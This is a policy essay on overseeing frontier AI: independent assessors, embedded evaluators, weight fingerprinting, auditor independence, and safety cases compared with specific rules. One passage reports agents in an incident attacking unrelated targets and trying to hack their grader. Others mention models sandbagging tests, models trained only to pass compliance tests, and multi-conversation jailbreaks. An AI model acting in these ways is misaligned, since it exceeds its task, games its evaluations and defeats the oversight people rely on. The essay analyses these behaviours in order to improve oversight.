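For its acceleration assessment, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. This was reasonable for studying a long trend, but an assessor checking an inability argument would need to run the model with its safeguards off and be able to train it further.

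In interviews, staff can explain what a number means and point to evidence an outsider would not know to request. But they have a stake in the answer, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

METR's verdict on the August report came 12 weeks after the report and 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, it makes about as much progress in 16 weeks as it used to make in seven months. METR also found it useful to know when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, because a model can help build its successor long before the public knows the model exists. An assessor that wants to influence a decision has to start before that date, so it needs to know the date in advance.

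### A contrasting investigation at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face, published in August, gave outsiders much more to examine. METR studied how OpenAI's agents reasoned and worked together during the attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites the inquiry when describing the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them.

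In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR explains the reasoning behind this openness (Cotra, 2026). She says METR published its methods but not its prompts or code, and that a careful reader's interpretation of the findings should be "about as good as mine". Readers of the acceleration assessment, by contrast, get METR's interpretation without most of the evidence. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because an account of how agents misbehaved in one incident gives competitors little help in building better models.

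METR had also published with few redactions when it worked with several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents inside a company could start operating outside its control. METR stated that no company had withheld anything important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

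Cotra argues that developers' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have assessors investigate and publish new evidence than check a structured argument like a safety case. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, independent scientists could join the debate over standards, and everyone could see which assessors were competent and which were too friendly to developers.

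She is right that an auditor can't verify a claim that a company has not stated clearly. But this is also a reason to require safety cases, because a company writing one has to turn "our models are well aligned" into claims that evidence could contradict. Reviewing a company's argument and running independent tests can also support each other. In its May review, METR found the gap in Anthropic's argument by reading it, and filled part of that gap with its own tests.

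### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, permanently. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to do this unilaterally, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.

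Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive this access. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that six METR staff can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consultancy, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

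Placing evaluators inside a company could give them enough time to assess a model, because they can follow it through training and don't have to negotiate access while the company prepares to release it. They are also harder to fool than a visiting team, because they can compare what the company writes with what its staff do every day.

One objection is capture, where the people who are supposed to check a company come to serve its interests. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may adopt the staff's assumptions and hesitate to write something that could lose them their access. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more broadly whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal.

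The comparison with banks partly supports this objection. A bank supervisor works for a public authority, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, which is voluntary. Anthropic responds by setting conditions: evaluators should have relevant expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The company also cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. These conditions address the obvious conflicts of interest, but evaluators still depend on the company for access, which it can give or take away without paying anyone.

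A legal requirement would address that better, provided the company could not replace an evaluator just for being critical. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI progress. A separate problem is who should pay, train and approve the evaluators.

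The other objection is that evaluators may see everything but be able to publish very little. Anthropic replies that it can't publish all the relevant information itself, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to examine the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The November assessment was an early trial of this arrangement. The public got the conclusions without most of the evidence, so a company can still make conclusions hard to check even if it can't veto them.

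### Is the model that was tested the model people use?

Even a perfect safety assessment is little use if the company releases a different model from the one assessed. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, discusses this problem in an August 2026 essay, *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* The mismatch can happen without fraud, because developers often adjust a model between testing and release and may later update it under the same name.

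Cryptography can help show whether a released model is the one an assessor tested. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one number in the model's weights will almost certainly change the fingerprint. An assessor could publish the fingerprint of the weights it tested alongside its results. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could then compute its fingerprint and compare the two.

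Users of a closed model see only the answers the company's servers return, so the company could publish the correct fingerprint but run different weights. An embedded evaluator with access to those servers could check for this. Some chips can also produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, but outsiders then have to trust the chip and how the company set it up.

Without such access, an outsider can send the same requests to the tested and released versions and compare the answers. If the two behave differently on one request in 1,000, someone who sends 3,000 random requests has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those. But models often give different answers to the same request, so the outsider might not recognise that the versions differ. This method can catch a careless substitution, but it is poor at detecting a small change that matters only for rare,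 dangerous requests.

The weights are also only part of the system. Its behaviour depends on the company's hidden instructions, the tools it can use, how long it may reason and the filters around it. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, which it had not noticed at the time. It therefore lowered its earlier assessment of its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. A fingerprint of the model's weights would not have revealed the gap.

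An assessor therefore needs to record the whole configuration it tested, and someone needs to keep comparing that record with the configuration in use. Developers change these settings too often to repeat every test each time, so the scope of the safety case should state which changes the argument allows for, such as a faster server or a new writing style, and which require a new assessment before they go live, such as removing a filter.

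## How can a government build a supply of competent, independent assessors?

By the end of December 2026, each of the six companies that signed the White House accord should have hired an outside auditor. Few organisations could do that job well, and even METR had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff on its assessment of Anthropic's research. Governments can pay for training and tools, but a competent assessor may still go easy on a client it depends on.

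### Why good assessors are scarce

There are few frontier developers, so an assessor that specialises in them has only a handful of possible clients. None of these developers has to hire an assessor unless a law or a large customer requires it.

The wider AI assurance market, which includes any service that measures whether an AI system is trustworthy, looks much healthier. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies in this market in Britain, with about 12,500 employees. But independent firms are a relatively small part of it, and a firm that checks recruitment software for bias may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities in a test about biological weapons.

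Staff are scarce too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. The developers want to hire the same people. British assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find staff with the right mix of skills, and they mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

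Assessors also lack an agreed standard to work to. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but the government found their quality hard to judge. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

These shortages reinforce one another. No firm wants to spend two years training specialists for clients that may never come, and developers can say, with some justification, that they can't find qualified assessors to hire.

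### What Britain has paid for

Grants can help pay for the development of new tests, which rival assessors can copy. The roadmap promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

Most of that money seems to have gone to one laboratory. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, to be run by NPL, the national laboratory for measurement science, to deliver the fund's objectives. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, values the contract at £10.5 million before tax, over four years from April 2026. The department awarded it without competition, on the grounds that no other supplier was technically able to do the work. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement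 means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund, which would have £500,000 left for other recipients if it covers the whole contract.

The centre may pass some of its money on. The programme for its launch on 10 November, in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, mentions future funding opportunities. In September, *One year on* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, still described the fund as opening for applications. Under the contract, NPL must deliver at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. It could meet both targets without enabling any new firm to assess a frontier model.

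A government still has good reason to start with measurement. Crick (2026) points out in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that someone relying on a test needs to know its conditions, how uncertain the result is and how far it applies elsewhere. Suppose two assessors each give a model 100 similar tasks, and one reports a score of 20 and the other 35. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 50, so their methods probably differ. Perhaps one counted refusals as successes, as OpenAI does. Without shared rules for such choices, a developer could hire whichever assessor's method gave the more favourable result.

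Progress has been slow, however. In October 2026, more than a year after the roadmap, the centre was still collecting evidence on which testing problems to tackle first. That month the Cabinet Office promised, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), to give details of further support for AI verification "in the coming months".

A government can also help assessors inexpensively by giving them free software. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several national institutes and independent evaluators use it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls for making Inspect the standard tool, which would lower the cost of entering the market. But if every assessor used the same software and ready-made tests, they could all miss the same problem.

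### Certifying people, methods and firms

A buyer who can't judge an assessor's work needs someone else to vouch for it. The British government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting firms. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial, and in Britain the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it.

The government chose to start with individuals. It judged that the market wasn't mature enough for the other two approaches, because firms offer very different services and there are few technical standards to hold them to. Certifying a method could also suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and it may take too long. Under one established scheme for cybersecurity products, certification takes six months to a year on average. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five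 months in 2026, so a testing method could be out of date by the time it was certified.

In June 2026, a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, began work to build an AI assurance profession. Its members, who include UKAS, NPL and the Ada Lovelace Institute, have an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. They are writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and working out what information assessors need from developers. By September all three were under way, according to techUK, but Britain still had no professional body to set and uphold standards for assessors.

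UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate is useful to a bank choosing a software supplier, but much less so to a government worried about a frontier model, because a company can have a sound management system on paper and still run a dangerous operation, as Occidental did on Piper Alpha.

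*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and his colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, which is close to the best of current practice. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends starting at the lower levels because the highest ones need technology that doesn't exist yet.

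The levels are only a proposal, but they would help readers judge how far to rely on an audit. A low level on METR's first review of Anthropic, for example, would have shown readers that the review's methods could not withstand a deceptive developer. However, customers might mistake a rating of the audit for a rating of the model. A company could advertise the high level of a very thorough audit even if that audit found its model unsafe.

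### Registers and licences in American states

Several American states are considering private bodies called independent verification organisations. Fathom, which campaigns for the idea, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that government would set the safety outcomes and licensed bodies would compete to verify whether AI systems meet them.

California has gone furthest. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. Fathom (2026) is the source for Virginia and Connecticut, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists Virginia's bill as enacted.

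| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations | Law since September 2026 |
| California, AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from covered audits after that | Law since September 2026 |
| Virginia, SB 384 and HB 797 | Tells a state commission to study a framework for verification organisations | Law since April 2026 |
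| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Sets up a pilot under the Department of Consumer Protection | The legislature passed it in spring 2026 |
| Minnesota | Would license verification organisations | A bill |

A public register lets anyone see who is allowed to audit, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. But being listed doesn't show that an auditor is competent. Designation under SB 813 could be better evidence of competence, because an earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, reserved designation for auditors that had demonstrated expertise to a state agency.

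Both Californian laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. For frontier developers, complying mostly means publishing a safety framework and following it. A registered auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework without judging whether the framework was good enough.

OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Auditors may end up registering in many states. But the accord's auditors are due to start more than two years before California's register has to exist, and waiting for international agreement would leave them without official rules for even longer.

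Competition between licensed verifiers could raise or lower quality, depending on what the companies hiring them want. In Fathom's model, companies choose to be verified because they benefit from it. An early version of SB 813, for example, offered certified developers a defence against certain lawsuits. If the benefit is that valuable, a developer will look for the verifier most likely to approve it.

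### When a company pays its own judge

Financial auditing shows the risk of an assessor depending on its clients for income. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that greatly overstated Enron's profits, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron provided less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was among the most important clients of the Houston office that did the audit. An AI assessor with five clients would depend on each of them far more than Andersen as a whole depended on Enron.

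Credit ratings have a similar history. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose which agencies would rate them and paid for the ratings. An agency that was too strict could lose the business to a rival. The official US inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad models and a falling housing market contributed to the downgrades, so conflicts of interest don't explain all of them.

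An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence of cause. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

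Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than a frontier model, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney again. Even so, the auditors in both groups worked in the same industry and had the same skills, and changing their incentives made them much more honest.

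### What does "independent" mean in the White House accord?

The accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't say who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, makes this criticism in *Schellman CEO* (2026). She points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Both could announce that an independent auditor had checked their controls, even if one gave an accounting firm a week to confirm that its safety committee met and kept minutes, while the other let specialists attack its monitoring system for three months.

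Desai has a commercial interest in this argument, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. Minimum qualifications would bring work to firms that already have them and keep out some competitors, possibly including small research groups that know more about frontier models than any accounting firm does. Her main point is still correct, and people without a commercial interest have made similar points. She also accepts that experience in assurance doesn't by itself qualify anyone to judge how a model behaves.

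California's AB 1405 sets some rules for AI auditors. According to a summary of the bill published by CalMatters, an auditor may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. It also may not conduct an audit if it has an interest or relationship likely to impair its objectivity, or retaliate against its own staff for whistleblowing. The state can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the matter to the attorney general.

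Rules on assessors' independence need to be detailed to work in AI. An assessor that helped to design a safeguard shouldn't later test it. Since 2002, US law has similarly barred auditors from keeping the books of companies they audit. Assessors often accept free access to a developer's models, as METR did with Anthropic's. That seems tolerable if they disclose it and could do without it. Owning shares in the developer is much harder to justify when one favourable report could raise their value. Rules also have to cover staff who leave. If an assessor's staff expect to work for a frontier developer next, banning job talks during the audit only delays those talks.

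Better rules don't guarantee better audits. The 2002 law also created a board to inspect firms that audit US public companies, and in 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 per cent of the audits they examined. The inspectors target risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Even so, the deficiencies occurred in a profession that has detailed standards and is more than a century old.

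### Taking the choice and the money away from developers

A pooled levy makes an assessor's future fees less dependent on giving developers favourable reports. Every frontier developer would pay into a fund according to its size, and a public body would use the fund to pay assessors at fixed rates. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. For comparison, Britain's contract for the Centre for AI Measurement is worth about £2.6 million a year.

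Under American financial law, listed companies pay a levy that funds the board that inspects their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. For AI, a government could likewise start by charging developers to fund an official inspectorate that re-runs a sample of private assessors' tests, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

A public body could also choose the assessor. In 2010 Congress told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities instead of letting banks pick their own. The commission published its study in 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but banks still choose which agencies rate their securities.

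Random assignment works best when there are many interchangeable assessors, as there were in Gujarat. Frontier AI has few, and they specialise. If only three firms can assess biological risks and two have advised the developer, only one is left. Rotation also loses the knowledge an assessor gains from repeated reviews, and METR found gaps in Anthropic's arguments partly by reviewing successive reports. Until the field grows, a public body could choose a suitable assessor for a fixed term of perhaps three years and make itself the only party that can end the contract early. The company could then not punish a critical report by ending the contract, and the assessor would have time to learn how the company works.

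### Protecting people who test without permission

Some of the most independent testers are academics and hobbyists who work without a contract. They find jailbreaks by using models in ways the developer's terms may forbid, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2024, more than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish such good-faith research.

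The law only partly protects independent researchers. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring computer hacking charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy is also a poor fit for research on questions other than security flaws, such as whether a model deceives its users. The EU's Code of Practice bans retaliation against evaluators, but it binds only the companies that have signed it.

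A government could offer similar protection by law to anyone who reports a dangerous finding to the developer first, avoids harming third parties and waits a set time before publishing. This would cost very little and would train future assessors, who could build a public record of good work before any developer hired them. The rule would be difficult to write, because someone extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. Requiring people to report the finding promptly and not to share the instructions would help.

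### A duty to be audited

Grants and registers do little for assessors who have no clients. A legal duty on AI developers to have their safety cases independently assessed creates demand that assessment firms can plan for, as happened in American accounting after Congress began requiring audits of listed companies in the 1930s.

No US federal law yet requires frontier developers to use independent assessors. A House discussion draft from June 2026, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have required large developers to be audited twice a year by a state-licensed verification body, according to the software company Airia. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI has backed another House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to embed outside evaluators. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal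 safety standards and was still only a proposal in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

If a duty to obtain independent assessment takes effect before there are enough assessors, legislators have to choose between delaying releases, accepting poor audits and excusing companies that find nobody suitable. The EU's Code excuses such companies. It would be better to announce the duty two years ahead and apply it first to the largest developers, so that assessors could hire and train people with some confidence that the work would come.

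Requiring companies to be audited also doesn't settle what happens after a bad report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to test frontier models. By mid-September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, but they had not yet created one.

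FINRA is a private nonprofit that examines American brokerages, writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI developers could solve several of the market's problems. Members' fees would work like a pooled levy, the body could hire permanent staff at private-sector salaries, and no single developer could dismiss it.

But FINRA has two advantages that companies can't create by agreement. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion puts them out of business, whereas an AI company expelled from a voluntary body could carry on as before. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, also oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Even with both advantages, FINRA's examiners missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, according to its own 2009 review.

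The founders would have their own interests. Three large developers could write testing rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or that are lenient about risks all three run. A government could reduce that danger by giving independent members most of the votes and reserving the right to reject the rules.

Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. They have the skill, and more incentive than paid auditors to find faults. But they would also learn their competitors' secrets, and they could exaggerate a problem to delay a launch or agree to go easy on each other. Their findings would give a neutral assessor useful leads to check, but would be too unreliable to base a verdict on.

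### Should government do the work itself?

Government testers avoid the worst conflict of interest because no developer pays their salaries, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. AISI, a public body, has attracted good researchers even though it pays less than industry, and it has found faults that developers missed.

AISI can't insist on access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it took 17 days to restore access. A private assessor under contract with the developer might have continued working, although the US government could have put pressure on that arrangement too.

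Governments also have conflicts of interest. Britain hopes to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in public services and wants the AI industry to grow, so ministers may not welcome a report that embarrasses either company. The Ministry of Defence had a similar conflict when it judged the safety of its own Nimrod aircraft.

Private firms can add staff faster than a government can, and a government that relies on several firms still has others to use if one fails. But a government with no expertise of its own can't tell which firms are good. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a congressional inquiry found that the US aviation regulator had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing's own employees.

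This suggests that government staff could keep the tests that need classified information and repeat a sample of everyone else's tests, while private assessors do the slower work inside companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a similar arrangement for Britain. AISI would help define what an assessor must be able to do, UKAS would certify firms that can do it, and public bodies would hire from the list of certified firms, especially for critical infrastructure.

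Procurement would give those firms a reliable customer that isn't a frontier developer, so they could afford to lose a developer's business. But procurement work, such as checking whether a hospital can safely use a model, would teach assessors a lot about testing and little about whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The firms would still need contracts or grants to assess the rarer and more dangerous risks.

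## Should a regulator judge compliance by safety cases or by specific rules?

Competent assessors still need to know what to check. A regulator can give them specific rules, such as tests every model must pass and safeguards it must have, or it can set a limit on risk and require the developer to argue in a safety case that its model stays below that limit. The choice matters most when a model meets every rule but still looks dangerous, or breaks a rule even though its developer can show it is safe.

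### One model under two regimes

Suppose a company has built a model that can answer questions about viruses as well as many specialists can. The model might help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. The company wants to sell access to it online.

Under specific rules, the regulator keeps a secret test of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a model must refuse or block at least 990 of them. The company must also install a filter that screens requests and answers, and check its customers' identities. It submits its test results and proof that both safeguards are running. An official re-runs the test, inspects the safeguards and finishes within a week. The model blocks 994 requests, so it passes. The official may suspect that an attacker could get past the filter by spreading a question over several conversations, but the test doesn't cover that, so the official has no grounds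 to reject the model.

Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets only the limit: the model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance that someone without specialist training carries out a biological attack. The company can choose how to show that its model meets the limit. It could use the red-team method from AISI's *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). Experts write requests that represent the help an attacker would need, and a red team measures how long it takes to get answers. The company adds the time attackers would lose to account bans, then estimates how many would give up and how much risk the model adds.

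Suppose 20 people a year would seriously attempt an attack, and unrestricted help from the model would give each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without safeguards, the model would add about 1 in 50 to the annual risk. If the safeguards are so hard to get around that only one attacker in 50 keeps trying, the added risk falls to about 1 in 2,500, which is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the model passes. If one in ten keeps trying, the added risk is 1 in 500, twice the limit.

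The reviewers would therefore have to focus on how persistent attackers are, which there is little evidence about. They might also hire their own red team to try spreading questions over several conversations. After weeks or months, they could accept the case, reject it, or accept it on conditions, such as selling access only to known laboratories.

Three months after release, the company connects the model to a tool that designs genetic sequences. Under the rules, it runs the test again. None of the 1,000 requests involves the tool, so the model still passes and the company can launch the new version that day. Under the safety case regime, the requests no longer represent what an attacker could ask for, so the company has to redo that part of its argument before launching.

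Rules can also delay improvements. If the company invents a better safeguard than the filter, it has to keep the filter until officials amend the rules. With a safety case, it can switch once it has shown that the new safeguard works.

The regimes also differ when someone publishes a new jailbreak. The company still complies with the rules as long as its model passes the old test. Under the safety case regime, the company has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes the limit.

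### What each approach gains and loses

Buhl and colleagues compared safety cases with specific rules on nine points in 2024. They judged safety cases better for flexibility, innovation and the allocation of responsibility, and rules better for transparency, consistency and developers' costs. They thought either approach could be better on gaming, regulatory capture and regulators' costs.

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
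|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Rules go out of date and may be hard to change | Developers can use whatever methods suit the model |
| Innovation | Developers gain nothing by doing more than the rules require | Developers can use better methods as they invent them |
| Responsibility | The regulator has to work out which practices are safe | The developer, which usually knows more, has to do so |
| Transparency | Rules are usually public, clear and fairly short | Cases may be confidential, long and technical |
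| Consistency | Officials can apply the same test to everyone | Much depends on the reviewer's judgement |
| Developers' costs | Compliance is often cheaper and more certain | Compliance usually costs more and is less certain |
| Gaming | Companies can exploit loopholes | Weak arguments may get past a reviewer |
| Capture | Companies can lobby the officials who write the rules | Reviewers have more room to do favours and may rely on companies for information |
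| Regulators' costs | Writing and updating rules is expensive, but checking is cheap | Setting up is cheaper, but each review is expensive |

Tests of biological knowledge show how quickly a rule can become outdated. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that in early 2023 AI systems mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice tests relevant to biological risk, but now clearly beat them on most of these tests. A 2023 rule that required models to score below an expert would probably bar every frontier model today. Officials could have kept raising the permitted score, but they would have had no reason to think each new score was safe.

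Responsibility matters most after an accident, when a company that followed the rules can blame whoever wrote them. John Crum, an executive at the oil company Apache who had worked on projects in British waters, told the Los Angeles Times that an operator with a safety case can't do this because "you're the one who wrote the plan" (*U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety*, 2010).

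Whether rules or safety cases are cheaper for a regulator depends on how many models it checks each year. Suppose it costs £4 million a year to keep the rules up to date and £50,000 to check each model against them, while a safety case costs £500,000 to review. Rules are then cheaper only if the regulator checks nine or more models a year.

### The case against specific rules

A company can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, borrows a phrase from research on British public services, whose managers could "hit the target and miss the point". AI developers can do this unusually easily, because they can train a model on requests like those in a compliance test. The model might then reliably refuse the test requests but help someone who phrased them differently.

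Companies can also argue that a rule doesn't apply to them. *Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) describes a dispute after the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in additional fines, partly because some older relief valves fell short of an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice" and that most American refineries had older valves that didn't meet it either. Hopkins argues that this technicality would not have helped BP under a general duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. An AI company could similarly claim that a test written for chatbots doesn't apply to an agent that runs laboratory equipment.

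The most serious problem with specific rules is that they cover only the dangers somebody foresaw. Developers often discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and outsiders discover more after release. If a model passes every required test but has a dangerous ability that nobody listed, its developer has broken no rule and had no duty to look for it. A pass may also make people less careful. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security about biological weapons.

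### The case against safety cases

The law professor Rena Steinzor opposed bringing offshore safety cases to the United States, and her main objection was their secrecy. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (Steinzor, 2011), she points out that only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative could see a complete British safety case. Outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had accepted a bad one.

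She also thought the British accepted too much risk. Official guidance used a limit of 1 in 1,000 for a worker's annual risk of death. On a platform with 200 workers, that would mean one death every five years on average. Operators had to go below the limit where this was reasonably practicable, so the actual risk could be much lower. Her objection still matters for AI because officials and companies could write into technical guidance a limit that the public would never have accepted in an open debate.

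Steinzor wanted the government to require the best available failsafe technology, publish compliance documents and impose strong civil and criminal liability. She doubted that the US offshore regulator, with 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities, could review safety cases properly. That objection is weaker for frontier AI because there are far fewer models to review.

British banking is a more worrying precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) promoted principles-based regulation, which sets broad goals and lets firms decide how to meet them. This is similar to a safety case regime, although firms didn't have to submit a formal argument for approval. The FSA checked that large banks had suitable procedures but mostly left business decisions to their managers. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, later said that a principles-based approach "does not work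 with individuals who have no principles". The FSA had planned "close and continuous" supervision of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that collapsed in 2007, but Black reports that the monitoring was remote and ad hoc.

The FSA's history also shows how an industry can capture its regulator without corruption. London was competing with New York for banking business, and the FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, told MPs that politicians had pressed the agency to be less intrusive. He summed up their attitude as "Can you not make your regulation a bit more light touch?" A government that hopes to attract AI companies could put the same pressure on reviewers of safety cases. Reviewers could give way by accepting a slightly weaker argument each time, and outsiders might never notice if the cases were confidential. Even without political pressure, reviewers who learn about AI mainly from developers may adopt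 the developers' assumptions.

Rules make this kind of favour harder to hide, because anyone who knows the required score can ask why a model that scored lower is on sale. But if companies capture the officials who write the rules, the damage affects every model until someone changes the rules.

Black doubts that the principles caused the FSA's failure. In the same period the FSA was strict with firms that sold financial products to the public, relying almost entirely on a principle that they must treat customers fairly. Firms had to show they achieved six outcomes at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with customers after the sale. They also had to send mystery shoppers to check on their own sales staff. There was no international competition for these customers, who were also voters. The same agency could therefore be strict or lenient under the same kind of law, depending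 on its political support.

Even honest companies have reason to dislike a regime that relies on judgement. Each company has to guess what the regulator will accept, which Black calls "interpretative risk". If the regulator punishes every wrong guess, companies will demand detailed rules. The FSA had only 11 main principles for firms, but the rules that expanded on them ran to several thousand pages.

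For AI, critics can add that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for the most capable models, so a strict regulator would have to refuse them all. Buhl and colleagues accept this consequence, arguing that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can produce an adequate case. Their position is consistent, but a regulator that blocked every new frontier model would face strong pressure to accept weak arguments.

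Accident statistics do not settle whether safety cases or specific rules are safer. Nancy Leveson of MIT, a critic of safety cases, wrote that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that published data, including data from the North Sea, do not support her claim.

### Do the conditions that favour safety cases still hold?

Buhl and colleagues listed six conditions under which safety cases are preferable to precise rules. They concluded in 2024 that frontier AI met them well enough to favour safety cases for deciding whether a release was too risky. Two years later, some of the conditions hold more strongly and others less.

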